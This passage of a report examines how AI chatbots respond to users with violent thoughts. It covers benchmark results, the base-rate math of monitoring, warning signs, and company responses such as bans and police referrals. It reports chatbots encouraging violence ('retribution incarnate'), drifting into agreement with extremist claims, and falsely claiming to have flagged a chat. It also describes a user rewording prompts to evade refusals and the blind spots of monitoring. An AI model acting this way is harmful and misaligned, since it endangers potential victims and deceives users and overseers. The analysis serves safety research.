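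The category also mixes practical help with encouragement. The researchers define it as giving instructions or strategic guidance, but they describe the results as encouragement, and their main example contains no practical advice. In that example, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend said he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back. It added that if he still wanted to "burn them", he should do so with her beside him, as "retribution incarnate".

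Without the chatbot, this user would have had no girlfriend to avenge. The product had a part in both the grievance and the encouragement.

In 59.6% of the 82 cases, the chatbot acknowledged the feelings behind the violent thoughts. This is not necessarily a failure, since a user who feels dismissed may stop talking, and Moore and colleagues point out that talking about thoughts of harming others can help a patient. It becomes dangerous when the chatbot also accepts the user's conclusion that violence is warranted.

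About one in 4,800 messages in the logs was confirmed as violent, while more than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. A monitor that flagged only violence would have missed nearly all of the sycophancy. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued more than twice as long as those without such messages. This correlation doesn't show that romantic messages prolong conversations, because users who are already attached to a chatbot probably write more anyway.

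These percentages can't be applied to ordinary users. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. People whose chatbots had talked them out of violence would have had little reason to take part.

### What changes in longer conversations

In the ISD study, the average risk score for chatbots other than Arya rose from 1.6 in the first turn to 2.1 in the tenth. Claude's average did not change, while Nomi's rose by 1.5 points. In some conversations, Nomi rejected extremist claims at first and repeated them as its own by the end. After a mainstream chatbot clearly challenged the user, its next reply agreed uncritically about a quarter of the time.

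Part of this increase may come from how the analysts tested the chatbots. Each conversation began with two fixed prompts, but after that the analysts could write their own, and they were told to press harder where a chatbot showed weakness. A real user who wants agreement might do the same, but the test can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of more pressure.

Moore, Mock and colleagues tested newer models on 589 excerpts of real conversation, usually about 20 messages long, from 18 users in the earlier collection of logs. They gave each model the conversation up to each user message and graded its next reply. They did not add the new replies to the conversation, so every model answered the same user messages, in a chat where another chatbot had often been agreeing with the user.

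The table shows some of the results on violence.

| Model | Replies that facilitated violence | Replies that discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original conversations | 14.6% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 14.9% | 20.6% |

The researchers chose many of the stretches because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, so almost any new reply would tend to look better. GPT-4o's second attempt is therefore a fairer baseline than the original conversations, and GPT-5.4 did far better than that attempt on both measures. The percentages cover every reply in the stretches, including replies to messages with no violent content, so GPT-5.4 did not necessarily ignore half of the violent statements.

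The evidence on violence is limited because it comes from 28 stretches of conversation for facilitation and 20 for discouragement, each set from only four users. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work, and an OpenAI model graded the replies.

GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm and violence less often when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation. Its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The extra length had no clear effect on how often it facilitated harm.

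A user may also reveal a problem gradually, over several messages. Peart and colleagues tested this with depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, but not violence toward others. They wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and added five remarks that were worrying only in combination, such as mentions of poor sleep and avoiding friends. All five remarks appeared in the last message in half of the test conversations and were spread out in the rest. Experienced mental health support workers judged what a good reply would be, and their answer almost never changed when the remarks were spread out.

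| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The low figures partly reflect a demanding standard. When the remarks were spread out, GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of conversations, but the support workers usually wanted the model to give firmer advice or put the user's safety before the task. An AI model from Anthropic graded all the replies and could have favoured the two Claude models. A large bias seems unlikely, because a researcher who scored 80 of the replies without seeing how the remarks had been presented agreed closely with the model's grades.

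Threat assessors face a similar task when they piece together small signs of fixation, desperation and preparation. A chatbot that misses five scattered signs of depression might also miss five scattered signs of a planned attack. Nobody has tested this, though, and the comparison may not hold, because a chatbot might respond more strongly to a single mention of a weapon than to a remark about sleep.

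### Why the tests disagree, and which models they cover

| Test | What the user did | Length | What it mainly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN | Asked for help with an attack after signs of distress | Short | Practical information |
| Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark | Asked one question | One turn | Practical information |
| Dukić and colleagues | Expressed extremist beliefs | Ten turns | Agreement and encouragement |
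| Moore, Anthis and colleagues | Talked with a chatbot in real life | Up to tens of thousands of messages | Both kinds of help |
| Moore, Mock and colleagues | Supplied real messages that researchers reused | About 20 messages, with longer versions | Both kinds of help |
| Peart and colleagues | Revealed distress during everyday tasks | 21 turns | Offers of support |

Which chatbots look safest depends on the test. Claude did best or nearly best in four of them, but in DelusionEval Claude Opus 4.7 discouraged violence much less often than GPT-5.4. Grok 4 did well in the ISD study, with a score of 1.3, but later Grok models did badly on several measures in other tests. Differences between model versions may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that the ISD study started with a fresh conversation and measured whether a chatbot went wrong, while DelusionEval measured whether a model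 could recover after another chatbot already had. A regulator who relied on one of these rankings could easily approve a chatbot that does badly on the other test.

Most of these tests are also much shorter than the recorded cases, some of which lasted months or ran to thousands of messages. Only the real chat logs cover use on that scale, and the researchers did not select those users for violence. The DelusionEval and safeguarding tests ran without the memory features that let some chatbots carry information between conversations. Memory could help a chatbot notice that a user is getting worse, or it could preserve a shared fantasy that would otherwise have ended with the chat.

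*Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the Christchurch Call Foundation has tested 11 chatbots on the risk of radicalisation to violence, using a new benchmark called Elevate. The foundation, which grew out of the international response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, designed the benchmark with its partner Digital Public Square. They built it around conversations, which suit the problem better than single requests.

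None of these studies measures whether a reply changed what anyone did. To test that directly, researchers would have to have a chatbot encourage people who might be violent, which would be unethical. They could instead compare what users wrote after a chatbot challenged a violent statement with what they wrote after it endorsed one, although the users who received endorsement might have been more determined to begin with.

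The results also go out of date quickly. CCDH ran its tests in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Meta has since said it fixed the problem, and Google and OpenAI have said they introduced newer models. The ISD study used ChatGPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Peart and colleagues tested the most recent models, in June and July 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones.

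GPT-5.4 responded much better than GPT-4o to openly violent or suicidal users, but its successor, GPT-5.5, rarely met the support workers' standard when the signs of distress were scattered. Better responses to explicit statements do not guarantee better responses to signs that emerge gradually, so each new model needs to be tested on both.

The old results stay relevant longer for open-weight models. A company can replace the model behind its own app, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so someone who prefers an agreeable older version can keep using it.

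## Finding a few attackers among a billion users

Before a company can step in, it has to find the dangerous users. This is hard mainly because they are so rare that even a very accurate monitoring system will flag far more harmless people than attackers.

### The base-rate calculation

The base rate is how common attackers are in the whole population that a company screens. Three other numbers describe how well the screening works:

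- sensitivity: the share of future attackers whom the system flags
- false-positive rate: the share of harmless users whom it flags
- precision: the share of flags that are correct

It is easy to mistake sensitivity for precision. A system that flags 90% of attackers sounds as if it would be right 90% of the time, but it could be wrong almost every time it flags someone. Bayes' rule shows how precision depends on the other numbers:

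precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. The formula divides the correct flags by all the flags.

Suppose a service has a billion users and 100 of them will carry out an attack within a year, a base rate of one in ten million. Suppose also that an automatic filter flags 90% of the attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else over that year. These numbers are assumptions, and the error rates are probably optimistic. The filter would flag 90 attackers and about a million harmless people, so roughly one flag in 11,000 would be correct.

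Now suppose that human reviewers read the flagged chats and keep 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people. Precision rises about ninetyfold, but only to 0.8%, or about one attacker in every 125 people who remain. The 10,000 false cases alone would be about twelve times the number of police referrals OpenAI would make in a year at its recent rate, which was more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026.

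The result doesn't depend much on the guess of 100 attackers. Even with 1,000, only 7.5% of the cases left after human review would involve real attackers. With 100 attackers, for half of the filter's flags to be correct without human review, it could flag only about 90 harmless people out of a billion.

The number of harmless users flagged depends heavily on the time period. If the filter made new mistakes each week at a rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 5% of harmless users over a year, or 51 million people. The real number would be lower because some people would be flagged more than once. Still, a company that reports a false-positive rate should say whether it is per message, per week or per user.

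A single accuracy figure can be even less informative. Lane and colleagues tested software on 839 quotations from Wikiquote and report that it detected terrorism 97% of the time. Only 28 of the quotations were labeled terrorist, so a program that never used that label would also have been right about 97% of the time. Terrorist quotations were more than 300,000 times as common in their data as attackers are in the example above.

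### Looking for people in crisis instead

Precision is much higher if the company looks for something more common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a billion users, that would be 1.5 million people. The table applies the same assumed error rates to different targets. The number in the middle row, which is also invented, represents users who are seriously considering violence, most of whom will never attack anyone.

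| Whom the company looks for | How many among a billion | Filter: correct and false flags | Share correct | After human review: correct and false | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future attackers | 100 | 90 and 1 million | 0.009% | 81 and 10,000 | 0.8% |
| People seriously considering violence | 100,000 | 90,000 and 1 million | 8% | 81,000 and 10,000 | 89% |
| People with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 1.5 million | 1.35 million and 1 million | 57% | 1.2 million and 10,000 | 99% |

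A flag is more often correct in the bottom row than in the top one because there are more attackers to find, not because the software is better.

Wrongly flagging someone for suicide risk may lead to an unnecessary helpline number, whereas wrongly flagging someone for planning an attack could bring the police to their door. A company can therefore act on much weaker evidence if it is offering help.

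OpenAI's estimate needs some caution because the company had to detect these conversations to count them. If its 0.15% figure were the uncorrected share of users flagged by a system with the error rates assumed here, the true share would be only about 0.056%, and most of the flags would be false. OpenAI gives no error rates for its estimate, but it warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* says that roughly three million ChatGPT users show signs of a serious mental health emergency. That total appears to add together psychosis or mania, suicide risk and emotional reliance on AI, so it may count some users more than once, since OpenAI says that some show signs of more than one.

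Many attackers are suicidal beforehand, so a search for people in crisis would find some of them. It would miss attackers who are angry but not desperate, or who ask only practical questions. It could also miss people in obvious danger. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that found such failures in safeguards against teen suicide, a far more common problem than mass violence.

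A company worried about attacks would probably do best to look for people who are seriously considering violence. They are common enough that a careful reviewer who flags one will be right fairly often, and they need attention whether or not they would ever attack. A reviewer who judges that a user is planning violence can be right even if the user later drops the plan.

### What an assistant should look for

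Some warning signs, such as a threat or a request for a weapon, can appear in a single message. Others appear only over weeks, including several of the warning behaviours that threat assessors use, such as fixation and identification. The evidence in this table comes from the studies of attackers and the recorded chatbot cases described earlier.

| Signal | Evidence from attackers | Who else produces it |
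|---|---|---|
| Threat against a person or group (one message) | Limited; 41 of 180 mass attackers had threatened the person or group they later attacked | People venting, gamers, writers of fiction |
| Request for means (one message) | Present in several chatbot cases, with no comparison group | Hunters, novelists, students, gamers |
| Stated intent to attack (one message) | Fairly good; about a fifth of mass shooters had told someone they planned a shooting | People making dark jokes, role-players |
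| Fixation (over time) | An established warning behaviour, rarely compared with the general public | People in a divorce or lawsuit, campaigners, devoted fans |
| Identification with attackers (over time) | Well documented among copycats | True-crime fans, historians, role-players |
| Last-resort language (over time) | Some; 18 of 180 mass attackers performed final acts, such as giving away possessions | Suicidal people who threaten nobody, people venting |
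| A move from fantasy to logistics (over time) | Good; the FBI found signs of planning in all 63 cases it studied | Novelists and game designers working out a plot |

None of these studies covers ordinary chatbot users. Suppose that a sign appears in 40% of attackers and 1% of other users. If the odds that a user is an attacker start at one in ten million, finding the sign would raise them 40-fold, to one in 250,000.

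Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but often weaker than they seem. Two unrelated signs that each multiply the odds by 40 would together multiply them by 1,600, but if the two nearly always occur together, the second adds almost nothing. A novelist writing about a school shooter may produce fixation, identification, last-resort language and logistics in the same week, all for the same harmless reason. A filter that treated these signs as separate evidence would greatly overestimate the danger.

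The subject of a conversation is a poor guide to whether a user is an attacker, because harmless users discuss the same subjects. Lane and colleagues looked for the words most associated with each of their categories. In the terrorist category, they found references to the "twin towers" and other buildings that terrorists had attacked, which a history student would also mention. In the extremist category, they found swearing, religious terms and references to American politics, which also appear in many ordinary arguments.

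An assistant should therefore give more weight to details that connect the violence to the user's own life. A user may name his school, ask when a real building is busiest, mention a purchase he has already made, or upload a photo of equipment. A gamer can plan an assault on an imaginary base in great detail without doing any of this. Real details don't prove that a user intends violence, because writers also set stories in real places. The teenager in Texas described shootings at his own school and is not known to have hurt anyone.

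Changes in a user's requests over time are also informative. A horror writer may have asked for violent scenes for two years, while another user started last month, after losing his job. Lane and colleagues propose a system that tries to measure such changes. It converts each statement into a list of 512 numbers that represent its meaning, treats the statement as a noisy measurement of the person's state of mind, and updates its estimate as new statements arrive. One furious statement should move the estimate only a little, while a steady drift would move it further. When the estimated probability of terrorism crosses a set level, the system alerts an analyst.

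The same approach could work on chats, but it would need data from real chats rather than public quotations. It could also miss an attacker who becomes quieter shortly before the attack, as the Pittsburgh attacker did on social media. A chatbot company could hardly treat silence as a warning, because people often stop using apps.

The most useful warning pattern would probably combine a grievance against an identifiable target, a feeling that no other option is left, and practical steps offline. A clear statement of intent should get attention even without the other signs, since there may be no time for them to appear. A question about weapons or a past massacre should count for little by itself.

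### Automatic flags and professional judgement

A classifier turns text into a score. It can process a billion users' messages, applies the same rule to everyone and works within seconds. Threat assessors usually rely on structured professional judgement instead. They work through a list, such as the TRAP-18, of factors that research has linked to violence, but they do not just add the factors up. They gather information from several sources, judge how the factors fit together in the person's life, and consider what could make the situation better or worse. They then decide what to do and review the case as it changes.

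Most of the information she wants is outside the chat:

- whether he has a gun or can get one
- whether he has just lost a job, a partner or a home
- what his family, colleagues and the police have noticed
- who is helping him, and what he still looks forward to

A chatbot could ask him about some of these things, but a would-be attacker may lie, and a novelist may find the questions insulting.

This lack of context limits what a human reviewer can add. The example's assumption that reviewers would dismiss 99% of the false flags is plausible when the filter made an obvious mistake, such as taking a line from a video game for a threat. It is much less plausible when the text is ambiguous, because the reviewer has only the same text to go on.

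Outside information can make a flag much more likely to be correct. If a school is already worried about a student, and one in 1,000 such students would go on to attack (another invented number), a flag from the same filter would be correct about 47% of the time, compared with 0.009% for an unknown user. A chat log is therefore most valuable when someone who knows the user is already worried. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police and OpenAI would each have had more reason for alarm if they had known what the other knew.

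Reviewers also disagree with each other. In the study of 19 users' chat logs by Moore and colleagues, an AI model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked 560 of the labels. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model and the researchers scored 0.57, and the researchers scored 0.61 among themselves. Most of the 28 categories have nothing to do with violence, but the figures suggest that a model can match trained people at this kind of labelling, and that trained people are not especially consistent.

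The same study offers a rare measurement of errors in detecting violent thoughts. The model read each message with the three before it and scored how well it matched a category from 0 to 10. For the most serious categories, including violence, the researchers counted only scores of 9 or 10. They confirmed 82 of the 133 messages the model had marked as violent thoughts about others, a precision of 62%. More than a third of the flags were wrong, even with this strict cutoff and among users who had reported serious harm.

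Those 51 wrong flags amount to about 0.013% of all the messages in the logs. If a billion people each sent ten messages a week, the same error rate would produce 1.3 million false flags every week. The real number could be much lower, because ordinary users probably write fewer messages that sound violent. Moore and colleagues did not design their tool to screen the public, but at that scale an error rate that looks tiny in a study can produce more false flags than a review team can check.

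### How many people read the flags?

According to its April 2026 statement on community safety, OpenAI flags material automatically, then has people review it in context, and applies structured criteria to the serious cases. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company described the reviewers as "a small team" trained on its usage policies, with the authority to ban accounts, but did not give the team's size.

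Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* suggests that the team was too small. It describes "a tiny group" that has to work through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. A backlog is dangerous because the clearest warnings tend to come shortly before an attack, so a flagged message that waits a week for a reader may be read too late to help prevent one.

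Reviewing the million flags in the example might take about 113 people, each working 1,800 hours a year. If the first check took five minutes per flag, it would take about 83,000 hours a year, or 46 people. The 10,000 cases that survived would need more care. If a dozen people, about as many as debated the Tumbler Ridge account, each spent an hour on every case, that would add about 120,000 hours, or 67 more people.

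A large AI company could afford that. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a larger workforce that OpenAI already pays to read users' chats. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that they do this to improve the company's models, so the work is separate from safety review. Judging danger takes different skills from reading for quality, but the comparison suggests that paying enough readers is possible.

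Five minutes may be far too little, though, for the users who matter most. Fortune (2025) describes a man with no history of mental illness who fell into about three weeks of paranoia through his conversations with ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the whole exchange, which was about a million words long. Reading it once at 250 words a minute would take about 67 hours. No team could do that for a million users, so reviewers looking for a pattern have to rely on software to select or summarise the chats, and may never see what it leaves out.

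ChatGPT had also repeatedly and falsely told the man that it had flagged the conversation for review. A user who believes this may assume that someone at the company has reviewed his situation and found nothing wrong, or that help is coming.

Human review is even less realistic for suicide risk. The filter in the example would produce about 2.3 million flags a week, and spending five minutes on each flag would occupy some 5,600 people. Human reviewers can take only a small share of these conversations, so the chatbot itself has to handle most of them well.

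OpenAI's early choice of what to look for may have mattered as much as the size of its team. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times report from November 2025, says that OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Fraudsters and influence operations are strategic adversaries, so this is fairly direct evidence that one company's monitoring focused on such adversaries first. It doesn't show that OpenAI ignored violence, since its system flagged the Tumbler Ridge user's posts in June 2025. But a reviewer trained to spot fraud rings may not recognise a lonely user who is losing the will to live.

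### Remembering earlier chats

A user can spread warning signs over several conversations. He may talk about hating his classmates in March and ask about the layout of a building in May, and a system that assesses each chat separately would treat the May question as ordinary.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy. A model trained for safety work writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier chats that suggested a serious risk. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. The notes are separate from the memory ChatGPT uses to personalise its answers.

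In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases across several conversations, the summaries improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. Within one long conversation, the May updates improved the rate by only 16% for harm to others, compared with 50% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't report the starting rates, so a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 91% or from 10% to 15%. In the second case, most replies would still be unsafe. The tests measured ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether the summaries help reviewers find dangerous users.

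The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. Despite this high average, a note could still present a scene from a novel as a fact about the user. ChatGPT would then treat that user's later questions with suspicion, and the user might never learn why. A reviewer should be able to compare the note with the original chat before taking any serious action.

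If the company deleted its notes after 30 days, it would lose much of a history like the Pirkkala attacker's, which lasted nearly four months. The company may also start with no notes on a banned user who opens a new account, unless it realises that both accounts belong to the same person.

### The privacy of everyone else

If the company kept notes on users for longer, it would find more patterns that develop slowly, but it would also hold sensitive information about many people who will never hurt anyone. In the example, staff would read the private chats of about 11,000 harmless users for each attacker the filter caught. Some of those users would have been discussing abuse, illness or a crime committed against them.

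Many people don't expect anyone to read what they tell a chatbot. The prompts that Cox saw included sensitive personal information. Constantin notes that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data has the duty to tell users. A user might reasonably accept staff reading chats to prevent a killing but object to contractors reading them to improve a model. Users can't make that distinction if a company is vague about both practices.

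Telling users about monitoring may lead attackers to hide their plans. It may also keep someone who is frightened by his own violent thoughts from mentioning them, so he loses a chance to talk himself out of them or hear that he should get help. Keeping the monitoring secret would avoid some of these problems, but it would mean deceiving millions of people to catch a handful of attackers, and reporters would probably find out anyway.

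A company can reduce the intrusion by reviewing material in stages. Software would read everything, reviewers would first see a short passage with the user's name removed, and they would read only the most worrying cases in full. But fiction and real planning look most alike in a short passage, so reviewers would need permission to read further when they are unsure, and the company would need to record how often they do.

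### Models that nobody monitors

All of these methods depend on a company being able to see the chats. No company can see them when someone runs an open-weight model on his own computer. Smaller models run on an ordinary machine, but larger ones usually need rented computers. The company that rents them out could in principle monitor their use, but it may have promised its customers not to.

Suppose 20 of the 100 attackers in the example run a model on their own computers. The filter would flag 72 of the remaining 80, and human reviewers would confirm about 65 of those. The number of false flags would hardly change, because nearly everyone else would still use the monitored service. Overall sensitivity would fall from 81% to 65% without any change in the software, and the company's statistics might not show the drop.

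The fifth of attackers who leave are unlikely to be a random sample, because people who worry about detection have the most reason to switch. Monitoring would then work best on users who are careless, impulsive or half want somebody to notice. It is still worth having, because many attackers are careless and some may hope that someone will stop them.

A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse violent requests before releasing it, but other people can remove that training, as they did with two models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. When someone uses such a model alone at home, the remaining warning signs are outside the chat, such as a remark to a friend or a newly bought gun.

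## What happens after a warning sign: refusal, support, bans and police referral

A company that sees a worrying chat can do anything from declining one question to calling the police. No published study seems to have tested these responses on people who were considering violence. The arguments about them rest mostly on general research on attackers and on a handful of cases.

### Refusing to answer

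A refusal withholds practical help, but the user can ask again. *«Окрема думка» реальності* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, reports that a Brazilian farmer reworded his questions to get past ChatGPT's limits. ChatGPT itself reportedly gave the Tumbler Ridge user advice on wording. A refusal that explains exactly what triggered it makes such rewording easier.

The changes that OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026 partly address this. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be more careful with information that could be misused if the user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. This should be harder to get around by rewording a question, because the earlier chats remain. But OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs, and a crime novelist may get worse answers without learning why. OpenAI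 keeps safety notes on earlier chats, and in its tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without those notes. That is reassuring for most people, but a test of everyday replies doesn't show how the notes affect answers to a crime novelist.

Under a stricter rule for teenagers, ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems even when a question looks harmless, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). The rule avoids having to judge intent, but it depends on OpenAI's software guessing ages correctly, and the company has published no error rate for those guesses.

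### Calming the user and offering support

A chatbot can also try to calm the user and direct him to help. This might change whether he wants to carry out an attack, while refusal only makes the attack harder. Support suits the attackers Peterson and colleagues describe, who leak their plans because they are in crisis and half hope that somebody will step in.

Most of the support OpenAI has described was designed for people at risk of suicide. In 2025, ChatGPT referred them to the 988 crisis line in the US and Samaritans in the UK. A suicidal attacker might well call one of these lines, but a man furious with his manager may feel that the chatbot has misunderstood him. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would put more emphasis on de-escalation and local sources of help.

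OpenAI has also admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might recommend a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give answers that violate those safeguards many messages later. If the same happens in conversations about violence, a user who talks for months would get the least safe replies when his plan is most advanced.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom users could reach through ChatGPT. For someone who is dangerous to others, that would be better than a phone number, because a therapist can ask about guns and follow up the following week. In many places the therapist would also have a legal duty to act on a serious threat.

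### Ending the chat

OpenAI also announced in October that ChatGPT can automatically end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account.

The best reason to end such a chat is that the chatbot may be contributing to the problem by agreeing with the user. A new chat starts without those replies. Ending the chat also interrupts a user who has spent hours going over the same fantasy.

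But the user may have had no one else to confide in. If he already feels that nothing is left except violence, an automatic cut-off could confirm that feeling, and he may move to a service that doesn't cut him off. When Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in August 2025, it told them not to use it if the user might be at imminent risk of harming himself or others. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly for the possible welfare of the model, so the two companies were solving different problems, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether to cut off such a user.

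OpenAI could soon find out which is right by checking what users do after ChatGPT ends a chat and whether they return to the same subject. It should also tell the public whether a person reads every chat ended for this reason. If nobody does, ChatGPT would be ending chats with the users it classifies as most worrying, without any follow-up.

### Pausing or banning the account

A ban takes the tool away, but it may also end the only view anyone has of the user's plans, especially if he moves to another company's chatbot.

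A ban may also add a grievance, because someone who believes that everybody has shut him out now has one more example. Peterson and colleagues have the same worry about schools that expel students for leaking a plan. This risk is a reason to word the ban notice carefully, but it is only a weak reason to leave the account open, since none of the recorded chatbot cases involves revenge for a ban.

Pausing the account is gentler than banning it, and the company can see what the user writes when he comes back. The company could also keep the account open but restrict it, so that ChatGPT discusses his feelings and nothing practical while a trained reviewer keeps following the chats. But it would then be knowingly serving someone it thinks might kill, and few lawyers would recommend that.

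OpenAI prefers bans in serious cases. Its April 2026 statement on community safety says it also tries to ban the user's other accounts, and that users can appeal. An appeal lets an angry user argue with the company, which then has another chance to notice how dangerous he is.

OpenAI tells nobody except the user about most of these bans, even though it may have decided that the person is too dangerous to have an account. Before closing an account, its reviewers should decide whether to alert someone, because they are unlikely to learn anything more afterwards.

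### Telling a parent or a trusted contact

A relative can do things that a company can't, such as lock up a gun, call a doctor or ask what is wrong. This should be most useful for teenagers, since most of the averted school plots were discovered because somebody spoke up.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, they also get one if the company closes the teenager's account for violating its rules on violence. OpenAI says it is working on alerts for paused accounts. Parents can't read the conversations. This protects the teenager's privacy, but a parent who doesn't know whether the chats were about a video game or a real school may not know how worried to be.

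OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that started in May. A user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and can send the contact a short notice that includes none of the chat.

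Trusted Contact covers only self-harm. Extending it to violence would be awkward because the contact could be the intended victim. If prosecutors are right about Acton, the dead in three of the eight attacks described earlier included the attacker's mother. A parent may also own the gun, or be the person the user is afraid of. The notice could instead go to a friend who lives elsewhere. Someone set on an attack could avoid naming a contact or remove one, so the feature would mainly reach people who half want to be stopped, though they may be the easiest to help.

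### How OpenAI's threshold for calling the police changed

The police can search a home, take away weapons and combine a chat log with what they already know. They can also seriously harm someone who was only talking. OpenAI has published four documents that describe when it will contact the police.

| Date | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | It "may" refer a case if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It does not refer self-harm. |
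| February 2026 | The risk must be imminent and credible, but the user need not have discussed the target, means and timing. |
| April 2026 | It notifies the police when a risk is imminent and credible. The flexible criteria remain. |
| October 2026 | It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. |

In the February letter to Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice president of global policy says that the company began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago" (O'Leary, 2026). This suggests that the work started before the attack, although the letter doesn't give the date the new criteria took effect. If they were in use before February 10, rechecking accounts banned for violence might have led to a referral in time. Any company that lowers its referral threshold should recheck its recent bans.

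The word "imminent" is also hard to reconcile with the letter. OpenAI would now refer the Tumbler Ridge user to police over her June 2025 chats, but she attacked eight months later. Either reviewers would wrongly think an attack was close, or "imminent" now includes dangers that could be months away. The looser meaning fits the evidence better because early signs often appear long before an attack, but it also covers far more people who will never hurt anyone.

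The April statement mostly repeated the February criteria. In *Too Little, Too Late*, the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré described its commitments as unobjectionable. In one small change, OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police, whereas in 2025 it had written that it may. When the BBC later asked about the Brazilian case, the company again said only that it may notify them.

Two hundred referrals in a quarter is about two a day. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for comparison. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, or about 700 a day. Governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the same six months, up from ten in the second half of 2025, when OpenAI disclosed data in only one case. Warnings about dangerous users therefore seem to go mostly from the company to the police.

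The total doesn't show whether the referrals were good. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI gives no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter. Rijo quotes OpenAI's claim that referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", which rests on links to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about cyberstalking in South Palm Beach, Florida.

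The first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could answer many of the open questions about referrals if it includes how many led to a visit, an arrest, treatment or nothing. It should also include the time between the first flag and the call to the police, because a correct referral can come too late.

### What other companies promise

Other companies have published broader rules, most of which apply to more than chatbots. Google says it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes that doing so could prevent a death or serious physical harm, and its examples include school shootings. Meta says it works with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Anthropic's privacy policy is similarly general and allows disclosure to protect people's safety.

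These rules allow a company to call the police but don't commit it to doing so in any particular case. OpenAI's criteria are more specific, and its quarterly figure, though limited, gives outsiders a basis for questions. Character.AI took another approach in late 2025, when it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. Young users lose their companion whether or not anyone has noticed a warning sign, and adults are unaffected.

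### The farmer in Brazil

The best-documented referral concerns a 36-year-old farmer in São Gabriel da Palha, Espírito Santo, Brazil. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that the farmer had talked to ChatGPT for about two months. According to the police, his messages pointed to a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. He wrote that he had offered a man 50,000, presumably in Brazilian reais, to kill both father and son, and that the man had refused because one of them was a child.

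OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The state police received the case on June 16, 2026. They arrested the farmer three days later, one day before they believed he would act.

His messages closely fit the description of an expressive attacker. In one quoted by Закон і Бізнес, he imagined killing about four drug dealers and becoming famous in his town. After that he would only have to kill one or two police officers and could die in peace. A prison sentence would not have threatened anything he said he wanted, but arresting him before he attacked would have prevented all of it.

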